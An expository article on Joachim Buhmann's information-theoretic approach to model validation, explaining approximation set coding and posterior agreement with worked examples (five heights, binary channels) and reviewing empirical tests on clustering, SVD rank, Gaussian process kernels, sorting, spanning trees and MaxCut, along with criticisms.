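# Joachim Buhmann's information theory of learning: approximation set coding and posterior agreement

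## The problem of overfitting and the answer Buhmann proposes

Approximation set coding and posterior agreement are two versions of a machine learning theory that the computer scientist Joachim Buhmann has developed at ETH Zurich since 2010. The theory concerns overfitting, which happens when a method of data analysis fits the random details of one data set so closely that its answer fails on the next. Buhmann proposes to measure how much information a method can reliably extract from noisy data, and to use that measure to choose among models and algorithms. According to the biography attached to his talk *Robust algorithmics* (2018), Buhmann studied physics in Munich and earned a doctorate for work on artificial neural networks. He did research in California from 1988 to 1992, then taught at the University of Bonn until he moved to ETH in 2003.

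### Five people, measured twice

Suppose a researcher wants to divide five people, A to E, into a short group and a tall group. The tape measure is not very accurate, so the researcher measures everyone twice, in centimetres.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement, X' | 160 | 162 | 167 | 177 | 181 |
| Second measurement, X'' | 159 | 163 | 173 | 178 | 180 |

Each row is a *data instance*, meaning one noisy set of measurements. The two rows share a signal (the real heights) and differ in their noise. A *hypothesis* is one possible answer, here one way to label each person 1 or 2, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all possible answers. Five people and two labels give 2^5 = 32 hypotheses; n objects and k groups give k^n. (Half of the 32 are duplicates, since swapping the two labels leaves the groups as they were.)

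The researcher needs a *cost function* to choose among them, a rule R(c, X) that scores how badly hypothesis c fits data instance X. Choosing the cost function amounts to choosing the model. A common one, the k-means cost, is the sum of the squared distances of all members from the mean of their group. On X', the lowest-cost division into two groups is ABC and DE, with a cost of 34, while putting C with the tall people gives a cost of 106. On X'', the two costs are swapped, so AB and CDE is the lowest-cost division. If C is really 170 cm tall, exactly halfway between the two pairs, then an error of 3 cm up or down determines which group C is put in.

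*Empirical risk minimization* chooses the hypothesis with the lowest cost on the data at hand. The risk is the expected cost over all the data the source could produce. Nobody has all that data, so researchers use the cost on the available instance, called the empirical risk, instead. *Sparse Mean Localization by Information Theory* (Díaz, 2017), a student project that Buhmann co-supervised, gives the usual assessment that the empirical risk is a good substitute when there are many observations, but its minimizer tends to overfit when there are few. In the example, a researcher who stops after X' reports the grouping ABC and DE, which costs 34 on X' but 106 on the second measurement, where a different grouping would have cost 34. This is *overfitting*, because the choice of grouping rested on the noise in one data instance.

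### Why a held-out test does not settle the matter

The standard check for overfitting is to hide part of the data, fit the model on the rest and count its mistakes on the hidden part. This works well for a spam filter, because somebody has marked every hidden message as spam or not spam, and mistakes are counted the same way for every method. In clustering, the data has no such labels. The researcher can still compute the cost of the first grouping on the second data instance, as above, but that cost is a poor guide to how many groups there should be.

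The three groups AB, C and DE cost 10 on both X' and X'', and no other division into three costs less on either. Three groups look better than two, but five groups, with everyone alone, cost 0 on both instances. A stricter test keeps the group means from X' and scores the heights in X'' against them. The costs are then 118 for two groups, 46 for three and 40 for five, so leaving everyone alone still has the lowest cost.

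Held-out cost is no better for deciding which clustering method to trust, because different methods can measure cost in units that can't be compared. The k-means cost is in squared centimetres, while a method that links similar people and cuts the weakest links adds up link strengths. *Information theoretic model validation for clustering* (Buhmann, 2010) raises the further difficulty that the second data set often contains different objects from the first. One therefore has to decide which grouping of the new objects corresponds to the old grouping before computing any cost. Where the measurements allow it, Buhmann suggests matching each object to its nearest neighbour in the other set.

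More data may not help either. In estimating the average height of Swiss women, the possible answers stay the same whether the sample holds 100 women or 10,000, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. But if the task is to sort the people in the sample into k groups, each extra person multiplies the number of hypotheses by k. Díaz points out that in such problems the hypothesis class can grow too fast for the hypothesis that fits the data best to approach the truly best one, however large the sample. This is one reason to report a set of good groupings rather than a single one.

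### Penalties for complexity, and Buhmann's objection

Statisticians had ways to choose the number of groups long before 2010, mostly by penalizing a model for its complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds twice the number of free parameters to minus twice the log-likelihood, a measure of misfit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) usually imposes a larger penalty, the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of samples. Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced, selects the model that allows the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

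These criteria assess a model of the data source, that is, of the probability distribution behind the measurements. Buhmann objected that this distribution is usually far more complex than the answer sought. Suppose the measurements are pairwise dissimilarities, one number for how unlike each pair of objects is. Then n objects give n(n−1)/2 numbers, but there are at most about k^n ways to divide them into k groups. For n = 100 and k = 2, the data consist of 4,950 real numbers, while the answer fits into log2(2^100) = 100 bits. With 1,000 objects, there are 499,500 numbers and the answer fits into 1,000 bits. Buhmann concluded that any approach that relies on estimating the distribution of the data must ultimately fail, because it needs far more observations than identifying a clustering does.

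That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody who uses BIC fits an unrestricted distribution over 4,950 numbers. One could assume that dissimilarities within groups have one mean and variance and those between groups another. That makes four parameters besides the grouping itself, and 4,950 numbers are plenty to estimate them. But the assumed form may be wrong, and then BIC penalizes the complexity of a source that does not exist. Still, it follows from the count that most of the detail in the measurements cannot matter to the grouping, and Buhmann builds on this part of the argument.

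Buhmann proposes studying the solutions instead of modelling the source of the data. Two data instances, he wrote, contain far too little information to estimate the density of the measurements, but two large ones suffice to determine how uncertain the solution is. The five heights illustrate this, though the example is much too small for the theory itself. Two rows of numbers are hardly a basis for a statistical model of the tape measure, but they are enough to see that A belongs with B and D with E, and that the place of C is uncertain. The problem is then to find how finely one can divide the hypothesis class before noise makes neighbouring solutions indistinguishable. Communication engineers had been working on a problem of the same form since the 1940s.

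### Codes, channels and capacity

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory deals with messages sent through an unreliable medium. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a *code*, a list of strings called codewords, each of which stands for one message. *Context sensitive information* (Buhmann, 2012), the slides from a conference talk in Portugal, illustrates this with 16 codewords of seven bits each. The sender transmits 1100110, and the *noisy channel*, Shannon's term for any medium that alters strings at random, flips the first bit. The receiver gets 0100110, which is not on the list, and looks for the codeword that differs from it in the fewest places. The closest codeword is 1100110, which differs in only one place, so the receiver recovers the message.

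The repair works for any single flip because any two codewords on this list differ in at least three places. Each codeword accounts for eight strings, itself and the seven strings one flip away, so the 16 codewords together account for all 128 strings of seven bits. A seventeenth codeword would differ from one of these in only one place, which is too close for the repair to work.

The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits per transmitted symbol. A code with sixteen codewords, each seven symbols long, sends log2(16) = 4 bits per codeword, so its rate is 4/7, or about 0.57. In general, a code of length n and rate ρ has 2^(nρ) codewords. Raising the rate at the same length means using more codewords, and at some point the receiver starts to confuse them.

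To say where that point lies, Shannon needed a measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* of a random choice is H = −Σ p log2 p, summed over the probabilities p of the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among 16 codewords has 4. *Mutual information* is the amount by which the uncertainty about the sent symbol falls once the received symbol is known:

I(sent; received) = H(sent) − H(sent | received)

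The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information per symbol that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each symbol. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some codes have an error probability that goes to zero as the strings get longer, and that no codes do at rates above capacity.

For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability δ, the capacity is 1 + δ log2 δ + (1 − δ) log2(1 − δ) bits. It equals 1 when δ = 0, and 0 when δ = 1/2, where the output is pure chance. At δ = 0.1 it comes to about 0.53. The seven-bit code, at 0.57, is slightly above that limit. On such a channel about 15 percent of its blocks would suffer two or more flips, and the receiver would decode every one of those wrongly. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.)

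In Buhmann's analogy with Shannon's theory, the hypothesis class corresponds to the strings, and measurement noise corresponds to the flipped bits. A codeword corresponds to a whole set of low-cost hypotheses that the noise makes indistinguishable, such as the two groupings that disagree only about C. Approximation set coding turns this analogy into a communication protocol with its own capacity. A model has to be informative, which means separating many possible answers, but also robust, which means that the separation holds in a second measurement. These requirements conflict. Putting everybody into one group is perfectly robust, but its information content is log2(1) = 0. Because the score is in bits, it also gives models a common scale for comparison, which held-out costs did not.

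Buhmann and co-workers later applied the scheme to sorting and to algorithms on graphs. Posterior agreement replaces the sets in approximation set coding with probability distributions over answers. *Provable Non-Convex Optimization and Algorithm Validation via Submodularity* (2019) describes it as a generalization of approximation set coding.

### The public case, 2012 to 2025

Buhmann has attached larger claims to this mathematics in his talks. His 2012 slides open with a page of "scientific beliefs", including that validating models matters more than designing them "when algorithms generate models". He also says in that talk that the task determines which information in the data is relevant. For example, a tissue image contains many bits, but a doctor who wants to know a patient's survival risk needs very few of them. Buhmann calls bits that are both relevant to the task and stable under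 noise "context sensitive information".

By 2015 Buhmann had extended the claim to algorithms in general. Computer scientists ordinarily compare algorithms by run time and memory. In *Information theory of algorithms*, a lecture at the Vienna University of Technology, Buhmann (2015) proposed also comparing them by their sensitivity to the signal in the input and their robustness to the input's fluctuations. His answer to the question in the lecture's subtitle, how precisely we should compute, is that precision beyond what the noisy input supports is useless. On this view, one can objectively rank different algorithms for the same task by the bit rates they achieve.

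Buhmann's most frequent example is medicine. In an interview for a Swiss business magazine, he told Berner (2018, *Künstliche Intelligenz*) that roughly half of the publications that hold today's medical knowledge cannot be verified. He also said that the challenge of artificial intelligence is to find algorithms that make sensible decisions even under uncertainty. A notice printed beside the interview, for a Zurich talk in April 2018, calls robust algorithm design the real and still unsolved challenge of digitalization.

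On 6 November 2018, at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles, Buhmann argued that algorithmics lays the foundation of modern science, which the abstract of *Robust algorithmics* calls a "bold claim". He reasoned that the steps of the scientific method (observing, measuring, and forming and testing hypotheses) all require sophisticated algorithms once experiments become complex, so the reliability of the science depends on the reliability of the algorithms.

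Buhmann took this further in 2022. In *Machine Learning* (2022), written for a summer school in Gran Canaria that July, he wrote that computers now allow people to create models too complex for anyone to memorize or even understand, though people can still control them and use their predictions. He expected an automated scientific method to follow, called validating its algorithms the foremost challenge, and offered his own validation strategy as a concept for the automation. His September talk at Oxford, *Algorithm Validation for Data Science* (2022), addressed the long chains of processing steps common in biomedical research, where the output of one algorithm is the input of the next. Buhmann said in the abstract that how to validate such a chain is an open question, since each compression of the data should keep as much as possible of the information that distinguishes one outcome from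 another.

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, including Buhmann, make the most recent version of this argument in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025). They treat robustness to covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives, as critical for real-world deployment. Researchers, they say, mostly judge it by accuracy and similar measures of task performance, without a theoretical justification for doing so. They propose posterior agreement instead, and report that it separates robust from fragile models better than accuracy does, and without labels.

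## Approximation set coding: choosing a model by how many messages it can carry

Approximation set coding starts from all the hypotheses that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The *approximation set* of a data instance X contains every hypothesis whose cost is within a margin γ (gamma) of the lowest:

C_γ(X) = { c : R(c, X) ≤ lowest cost on X + γ }

At γ = 0, the approximation set contains only the lowest-cost hypothesis. As γ grows, the set includes more of the hypothesis class, and eventually all of it.

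In the earlier example, five heights are divided into two groups. At γ = 0, the approximation set of X' contains only the grouping ABC and DE, and that of X'' contains only AB and CDE, so the sets don't overlap. At γ = 72, the difference between the costs of 34 and 106, both sets contain both groupings, so they overlap completely. At γ = 139, each set gains a third grouping, but widening the margin this far adds only disagreement, because the new grouping is ABCD and E for X' and A and BCDE for X''.

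### The protocol

To find the best margin in general, Buhmann imagined a sender and a receiver who communicate by solving the same data analysis problem. A *problem generator*, which supplies the data, acts as the noisy channel between them. Each message is a permutation of the objects, which swaps their names.

1. Sender and receiver agree on a cost function and a margin, and both get the data instance X'.
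2. The sender draws a list of random permutations and shares it with the receiver. Each permutation turns X' into a renamed problem with its own approximation set, which serves as a codeword.
3. The sender picks one permutation and tells only the problem generator.
4. The generator draws a new data instance X'', applies the permutation to it, and hands the result to the receiver.
5. The receiver computes the approximation set of this renamed instance and looks for the permutation on the list whose codeword overlaps with it most.

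Suppose we want to find three groups in the heights, and the message is "swap B and D". On X' the best grouping is AB, C and DE, so the codeword for this message is AD, C and BE. The receiver gets the second measurement with the heights of B and D swapped, finds the grouping AD, C and BE, and identifies the message.

In a note to his chapter *SIMBAD* (2013), Buhmann calls communication a metaphor. He uses it to work out how precisely one can approximate the lowest-cost solution, not to propose a way of sending messages.

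### The error bound and the score

Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the two approximation sets, and Δ the size of their overlap when the receiver has the right permutation. T is the number of distinct messages that renaming could produce, and M is the number of messages on the sender's list.

The receiver can go wrong only if some other permutation on the list gives an overlap of at least Δ. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of them does so is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. A random renaming scatters the s₁ hypotheses of the first set over T possible places, so on average s₁s₂/T of them land in the receiver's set. *Markov's inequality* states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a value v with a probability of at most its average divided by v. Together these give

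P(error) ≤ M · s₁s₂ / (TΔ)

If the list contains M = e^(nρ) permutations for n objects, the rate is ρ nats per object, and the bound becomes

P(error) ≤ e^(−n(I − ρ)), where I = (1/n) ln( TΔ / (s₁s₂) )

So if the rate is below I, the error probability goes to zero as the number of objects grows. The maximum of I over all margins is the *approximation capacity*.

Buhmann also writes the score as a sum, with |C| for the size of the hypothesis class:

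nI = ln(T/s₁) + ln(|C|/s₂) − ln(|C|/Δ)

The term ln(T/s₁) is the logarithm of how many sets of size s₁ fit side by side among the sender's messages, and ln(|C|/s₂) is the receiver's counterpart. The last term subtracts more as the overlap shrinks, so smaller sets raise the score only while they still overlap.

One can do the count for the heights by hand. The table uses the best margin for each number of groups. Groupings that differ only in their labels count as the same.

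| Groups | Groupings that renaming can produce (T) | Size of each set, and of the overlap | TΔ/(s₁s₂) | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Held-out cost favoured five groups, but here three groups win. With everyone alone, swapping names changes nothing, so no message gets through. Two groups allow ten groupings, but they have to be used in pairs because the noise confuses the two places for C, which leaves five messages. (The guarantee about errors is for large n, so five people can only illustrate the counting.)

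To select a model, one finds the γ that gives the highest I for each cost function, then picks the cost function whose highest I is largest. For large n, the number of messages is about e^(nH), where H is the entropy of the group sizes in nats. Without noise, k groups of equal size can therefore carry ln k nats per object, the most possible for k groups.

### Weights in place of counting

Counting hypotheses is infeasible for real data because there are far too many, so Buhmann used weights from statistical physics instead. He gives each hypothesis c a *Boltzmann weight*, e^(−βR(c, X)), which falls exponentially as its cost R(c, X) rises. The sum of the weights on one data instance replaces the size of its approximation set. To measure the overlap, he multiplies each hypothesis's weights on X' and X'' and sums the products.

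The *inverse temperature* β (beta) replaces γ. At β = 0 every hypothesis has weight 1, which corresponds to an unlimited margin, and a large β concentrates the weight on the best few hypotheses. In his 2012 slides, Buhmann equates the margin with 1/β. The sums still run over the whole hypothesis class, but physicists have methods for approximating them, such as random sampling and mean-field approximation. The latter treats each object as if it responded only to the average behaviour of the others.

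### A check against Shannon

The slides test the scheme on a problem with a known answer. The two data instances are n-bit strings that differ in a fraction δ of their bits. The hypotheses are all 2^n strings of that length, and a string's cost is the number of bits in which it differs from the data instance.

The sums split into one factor per place. Each place contributes 1 + e^(−β) to the sum for a single instance. To the joint sum it contributes 1 + e^(−2β) where the two strings agree and 2e^(−β) where they differ. With T = 2^n, the score in nats per bit sent simplifies to

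I(β) = ln 2 + (1 − δ) ln cosh β − ln(1 + cosh β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives cosh β = (1 − δ)/δ. At that point the score equals Shannon's capacity for a channel that flips each bit with probability δ.

For δ = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.53 bits when β ≈ 2.89. At β = 1 the approximation is too coarse, and the score is only about 0.22 bits. At β = 5 it is too fine, and the score is 0.36 bits. At β = 8 the score is slightly negative, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

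This is a good sign for the scheme, because a looser argument could easily have given a lower number. But the example is favourable, because counting differing bits is the right cost function for noise that flips bits independently. In clustering, the researcher is still trying to find the right cost function.

### Tests on data

Buhmann, Chehreghani and colleagues (2012), in *Information Theoretic Model Selection for Pattern Analysis*, applied the method to Gaussian mixtures, which model data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. One experiment used 10,000 points in the plane drawn from five clouds, allowed the model up to ten, and used BIC as the baseline. Chehreghani (2013), in *Information-Theoretic Validation of Clustering Algorithms*, reports that the method's results for mixtures agree with BIC's. Because the points came from Gaussians, BIC's assumptions held, and the method could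 at best be expected to match it.

Another experiment used 500 points from two clouds in 100, 500 and 3,000 dimensions. With too few points per dimension, one can no longer tell from the data where the clouds lie. Physicists had already studied this transition, and Chehreghani found that the capacity follows it.

The role-mining experiment is more convincing because it has an outside measure of success. Companies control access to computer systems by giving employees roles, which are bundles of permissions. Role mining tries to recover the roles from a table of who has which permission. On synthetic data, a model that allows several roles per person estimated the roles more accurately than a model that allows only one, and it also had higher capacity. On real data, the researchers used 20 percent of a new user's permissions to determine the user's roles, then predicted the other 80 percent.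 The roles with the highest capacity gave the lowest prediction error.

The method has a problem with continuous hypotheses, because a continuous space has room for infinitely many messages and its capacity is therefore infinite. Frank and Buhmann (2011) point this out in *Selecting the rank of truncated SVD by Maximum Approximation Capacity*, where they choose the rank k of a *truncated singular value decomposition* (SVD), which approximates a table of numbers by a simpler one built from k components. Leaving the infinite term out of the formula did not help, because solutions then appeared to become more stable as the rank increased. Frank and Buhmann therefore allowed only a finite number of messages, within a limited distance of the best solution. The number of messages mainly affected the stability of the calculation, but the distance mattered because messages could not be told apart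 if it was too small, and the capacity became infinite again if it was too large.

With these limits in place, the method found the correct rank of 4 in data from four Gaussians. Frank and Buhmann then compared it with BIC, a more exact approximation of the Bayesian quantity that BIC approximates, and a method related to cross-validation. All the methods chose a rank between the true number of components and the rank that removed noise best. At very high noise they all chose 1. The new method performed about as well as the older ones, but no better.

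On gene expression data, the method ranked different cost functions, which BIC cannot do. Busetto, Chehreghani and Buhmann (2012), in *Approximation set coding for information theoretic model validation*, used 295 mussel genes measured over 12 months. To get two data instances, they split each gene's measurements in two and computed the correlations between genes in each half. *Pairwise clustering*, which rewards high average similarity within groups, had a capacity of 1.03. *Correlation clustering*, which sums penalties for grouping dissimilar pairs and separating similar ones, had a capacity of 0.272. The slides give the advantage as a factor of 3.5, and also report that pairwise clustering extracted 30 percent more information than normalized cut, a method that cuts weak links between groups of balanced size.

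Part of that gap comes from the number of groups. Pairwise clustering found seven, which BIC supported, while correlation clustering found two. Two groups can carry at most 1 bit per gene, or 0.69 nats, so correlation clustering could not have reached 1.03 in either unit. Chehreghani later added an adjustable shift to the similarities, and correlation clustering then extracted the most information of all the methods compared when given the right shift and similarity measure. The 2012 ranking therefore applies to the particular versions tested. The comparison with the other clustering methods also lacked an outside check like the hidden permissions in role mining.

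Approximation set coding did less well in a later test on Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth curves to data using a function called a kernel to specify what kind of curve to expect. In *Model Selection for Gaussian Process Regression by Approximation Set Coding*, Fischer, Gorbach and colleagues (2016) compared two variants of the method with cross-validation and with maximum evidence, the standard Bayesian criterion. All of them usually identified the kernel behind synthetic data. But when the kernel was known and only its settings had to be chosen, the test errors of both variants had a higher median and a wider spread across 128 synthetic data sets than those of the standard methods. On land temperatures for the 365 days of the year, the exponential kernel had the lowest test error and the rational quadratic kernel had the second lowest. Maximum evidence selected the exponential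 kernel, cross-validation selected the rational quadratic, and both variants of approximation set coding selected a third kernel.

### Does maximizing capacity prevent overfitting?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. An answer overfits if it depends on the noise in one data instance.
2. Two instances are enough to show which differences between answers depend on the noise.
3. The highest rate at which messages get through marks the finest distinctions that the noise allows.
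4. Rates are comparable across models, so the model with the highest rate is the best choice.

The definition in the first premise is reasonable, but it leaves out errors that repeat across measurements. If the tape measure reads 3 cm too high for C on both occasions, both rows put C with the tall people, and the score counts this as reliable information. The score also counts structure that is real but irrelevant. If two laboratories processed the genes differently, a grouping by laboratory would be stable and would carry many bits.

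To argue that two instances are enough, Buhmann relies on an analogy with physics, where an average over a long time can replace an average over many copies of a system. Here, many objects replace many repeated measurements. That works if the noise is roughly independent from object to object, but not if one faulty batch affects half of them. The sums per object must also converge as n grows, and according to a note in *SIMBAD*, one must prove a property of this kind for each cost function. Selecting among many cost functions on the same two instances can also overfit, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

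The third premise is stronger than the bound justifies. The union bound and Markov's inequality show that communication is reliable at rates below I, but they don't rule out reliable communication at higher rates. Shannon proved both results for the binary channel, while the 2010 paper proves only the first for clustering. If the bound is tight for one cost function and loose for another, the better model could get the lower score.

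Comparing rates is also not entirely neutral. Buhmann says that the bits refer to a hypothesis class, and the SVD experiments show that they also depend on which messages the researcher allows. Comparing two methods for grouping the same genes is reasonable because they share most of this background, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a clustering to have more bits than a curve fit, since those two do not.

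Even so, the method does guard against the kind of overfitting in the heights example, where the answer changes with the noise.

### The dispute over stability

Buhmann had already published a simpler version of the idea in 2004, with Tilman Lange, Volker Roth and Mikio Braun. Their method chooses the number of groups by *stability*, meaning how little a grouping changes from one sample to the next. As von Luxburg (2010) describes it in *Clustering stability*, the method clusters two separate parts of the data, extends each grouping to the points of the other part, and counts disagreements. Instability tends to rise with the number of groups even in data without clusters, so Lange and colleagues divided it by the instability of randomly shuffled labels and chose the number of groups with the lowest ratio.

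Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál criticized the principle itself in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). They proved that if exactly one grouping has the lowest cost on the whole population, then any method that approaches the lowest cost as samples grow is stable in the limit, whether or not the number of groups is sensible. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means has exactly one best solution for every k, which is to divide the range into k equal intervals. It is therefore stable for every k, although the data have no clusters.

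Another of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With three groups, k-means does equally well by splitting either interval, so it is unstable. If the right-hand interval holds slightly more points, splitting that interval is the single best solution, and k-means becomes stable. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability reflects symmetries in the data, and that its success in choosing the number of groups is the exception rather than the rule. Buhmann cited them in 2010 and wrote that stability gives "highly satisfactory results" in applications but that its theoretical foundation was still disputed.

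Approximation set coding addresses part of this. Ben-David and colleagues note that a method that always returns a single group is perfectly stable, but approximation set coding gives it a score of 0 bits. The score should also be less erratic in the example with two intervals. If the margin is wide enough to include both ways of splitting, each approximation set and their overlap double in size. That halves TΔ/(s₁s₂), which lowers the score by 1/n bits for n objects. With thousands of points, exact symmetry in the data hardly changes the score.

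The evenly spread points are a harder case. Every k is stable there, and more groups carry more bits, so the score should rise with k until the noise blurs the borders between neighbouring groups. The highest score would therefore go to some number of groups, perhaps a large one, even though the data have none. One can defend this because Buhmann asks how finely the data allow us to divide the objects, but many people who use clustering want to know how many clusters exist in nature.

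The best number of groups also depends on how the two data instances differ. If a second measurement of the two intervals moves each point only slightly, splitting an interval gives a reproducible result, and three groups score higher than two. If the second measurement puts each point at a random place within its own interval, splitting an interval adds no information, and two groups are enough. The points are spread over the same two intervals in both cases, so the researcher has to decide which variation counts as noise before using the score to choose the number of groups.

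## Posterior agreement and the information content of algorithms

Posterior agreement starts from the Boltzmann weights that replace counting in approximation set coding. Dividing each weight by the sum of them all, Z(β, X), makes them add up to 1 and gives the *Gibbs posterior*:

p(c | X) = e^(−βR(c, X)) / Z(β, X)

The Gibbs distribution is a posterior in the sense that it gives the probability of each answer once the data are known, but it needs only a cost function, not a prior or a noise model. Díaz justifies its exponential form on the grounds that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same expected cost, so it adds no preferences beyond those in the costs.

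The *posterior agreement* of two data instances is the sum of p(c | X′) p(c | X″) over all hypotheses. This is the probability that two hypotheses, one drawn at random from each posterior, turn out to be the same. In *Decision making under uncertainty*, a set of slides from 2013, Buhmann scores a method by

E[ log( T Σ p(c | X′) p(c | X″) ) ]

where T is again the number of possible messages and E is the average over all pairs of data instances that the source could produce. The highest value of this score over all β is the *generalization capacity*. If each posterior spreads its weight evenly over an approximation set, the sum equals Δ/(s₁s₂), and the expression inside the logarithm is the same as in approximation set coding.

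### Too flat, too sharp

The five heights show the effect of β. The hypotheses are again the ten divisions into a pair and a trio, so T = 10. The table gives the posterior weights of the two best groupings on the first measurement. On the second measurement, the two percentages are swapped.

| β (per cm²) | ABC and DE | AB and CDE | T × agreement | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.01 |
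| 0.016 | 69% | 22% | 3.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.015 | −6.1 |

At β = 0.001, the posteriors are nearly identical only because both are nearly flat, which is underfitting. At β = 0.1, each posterior puts almost all its weight on one grouping, and the two groupings differ, which is overfitting. The score peaks at about β = 0.016. The peak is lower than the log2(5) = 2.3 bits obtained by counting sets, because a Gibbs posterior cannot weight the two best groupings equally while excluding the other eight.

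The score also depends on how T is defined. Suppose a cost function ignores the heights and always prefers AB and CDE. With a large β, both posteriors put all their weight on that grouping, so the agreement is 1 and the score is log2(10) = 3.3 bits, although the answer contains no information about the data. Buhmann's 2013 definition of T prevents this by counting a renaming as a message only if renaming the people in the data also renames them in the posterior, and if the posterior changes as a result. No renaming meets both conditions when the cost function ignores the heights. Some later papers replace T with the size of the whole hypothesis class, which is simpler but removes this safeguard.

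### Evidence, cross-validation and stability

*Bayesian model evidence* is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the model's prior. One special case shows how it relates to posterior agreement. Let the cost be minus the log-likelihood, set β = 1, give all hypotheses the same prior probability, and let T be the size of the hypothesis class. If the noise in the two instances is independent, Bayes' rule gives

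log( T Σ p(c | X′) p(c | X″) ) = log p(X″ | X′) − log p(X″)

The right-hand side measures how much knowing the first instance improves the model's prediction of the second. Cross-validation uses only the term log p(X″ | X′), which measures how good that prediction is. A model that predicts well before it receives any data can therefore do well on evidence and cross-validation but have a low posterior agreement. Outside this special case the methods have less in common, because evidence requires a likelihood and posterior agreement does not.

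Buhmann's theory also differs from ordinary stability measures in how it uses the word "capacity". A higher capacity is better in his theory because it includes only the information that the second data instance confirms, whereas in *A Mathematical Theory of Learning* (2014) a lower capacity means a more stable learner.

### Algorithms that discard answers step by step

An algorithm also produces a posterior at every step. In his 2015 lecture, Buhmann described an algorithm as a posterior that evolves, and possibly contracts, during the computation. All hypotheses start with equal weight. Each step removes some or reduces their weight, and usually one remains at the end. The number of steps has the same role as β. Stopping too early leaves the answer vague, while running to the end may fit the noise. The *information content* of an algorithm is the highest score it reaches at any step, and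 that step is the best place to stop.

In an early test, Buhmann's 2012 slides compare two standard sorting methods on 16 items when some comparisons give the wrong result. MergeSort sorts each half of a list separately and then merges the halves. It needs few comparisons, so it has little chance to correct an error. BubbleSort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is slow, but a later pass can repair an earlier mistake. To make MergeSort more robust, the researchers repeated each comparison up to seven times and took the majority result. If 10 percent of single comparisons are wrong, a majority of seven is wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time, but it requires seven times as many comparisons.

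Sixteen items have 16! possible orders, so a perfect sort yields about 44 bits. Without a limit on run time, BubbleSort had the highest capacity. At high noise it also extracted the most information per comparison, and it still beat MergeSort with majority voting when the researchers limited its steps. Buhmann called the study preliminary. Busse (2012) developed the analysis further in his thesis *Information in Orderings* and derived a new sorting algorithm for noisy comparisons.

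The spanning-tree problem isolates the effect of an algorithm's intermediate steps. A *spanning tree* connects all the points of a network without forming a loop, and the minimum spanning tree is the one whose edges have the lowest total weight. Prim's algorithm grows a single tree by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that reaches a new point. Kruskal's algorithm repeatedly adds the lightest edge that joins two separate pieces. Reverse-delete starts with the full network and repeatedly removes the heaviest edge it can without disconnecting the network. If no two weights are equal, all three return the same tree, so any difference in information content must come from the order in which they discard alternatives.

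Buhmann's 2013 experiment used 100 points, random weights and Gaussian noise. If every pair of points has an edge, there are 100^98 possible spanning trees, so specifying one takes about 651 bits. Each edge belongs to 2 percent of these trees. Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms commit to an edge at the first step, which rules out the 98 percent of trees that lack it. Deleting an edge rules out only the 2 percent that contain it. Bian, Gronskiy and Buhmann (2016), in *Greedy MAXCUT Algorithms and their Information Content*, report that reverse-delete benefits from delaying its decisions in this way. Gronskiy and Buhmann (2014), in *How informative are Minimum Spanning Tree algorithms?*, found that stopping early gives a set of trees more stable than the minimum spanning tree.

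Bian and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, on the *MaxCut* problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two sets so that the edges between the sets have the largest total weight. Four of their five algorithms assign points to a set one at a time. The fifth, edge contraction, merges the two ends of the lightest edge, which keeps them in the same set but leaves open which one. They found ways to count the remaining solutions exactly, and estimated the scores from 1,000 pairs of noisy networks for each of two kinds of noise.

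As the algorithms ran, the information rose, peaked and fell back to zero. Edge contraction had the highest information content under both kinds of noise. A randomized algorithm was very fragile, although it guarantees at least 1/2 of the best possible value and its deterministic counterpart guarantees only 1/3. Its random choices make it take different paths on the two instances, which reduces the overlap. An algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee can therefore be less robust to noise.

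One kind of noise in this study replaced each weight w by 1 − w with probability p. All five algorithms reached the maximum information content at both p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 1, the noise reverses every weight in both instances, so they match each other exactly but misrepresent the original network.

### Choosing kernels

In the Gaussian process study described earlier, Fischer and colleagues estimated the score by randomly dividing each data set into two halves 256 times and averaging the results. The criterion did worse than evidence and cross-validation on kernel settings and on the temperature data. It also failed to select the best kernel on 9,568 hourly records from a power plant. The exponential kernel had the lowest test error there, but both variants of the criterion selected the squared exponential and maximum evidence selected the periodic kernel. Fischer and colleagues defended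 the squared exponential on both data sets after inspecting the fitted curves, which is weaker support than a low test error. They also report that they often could not compute the score because a matrix calculation failed. Their formula may contribute to the poor selections, because it multiplies the overlap of the posteriors by the prior, whereas the identity given above would divide by a prior that is not flat. Multiplying can favour a kernel just because its distributions are narrow.

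### Problems with very many parameters

In *Posterior Agreement for Large Parameter-Rich Optimization Problems* (2018), Buhmann, Dumazert and colleagues proved that the score has a peak in two large problems, sparse minimum bisection and Lawler's quadratic assignment problem. A problem is parameter-rich if the cost of each solution is a sum of N random weights and N grows faster than log m, where m is the number of solutions. Sparse minimum bisection chooses two small sets of d points each from a network to minimize the total weight of the edges between them. Lawler's problem matches n objects to n places, with a separate random weight for every pair of matches. The proofs assume that all weights have the same distribution, that extreme weights are rare, and that the weights within any one solution are independent.

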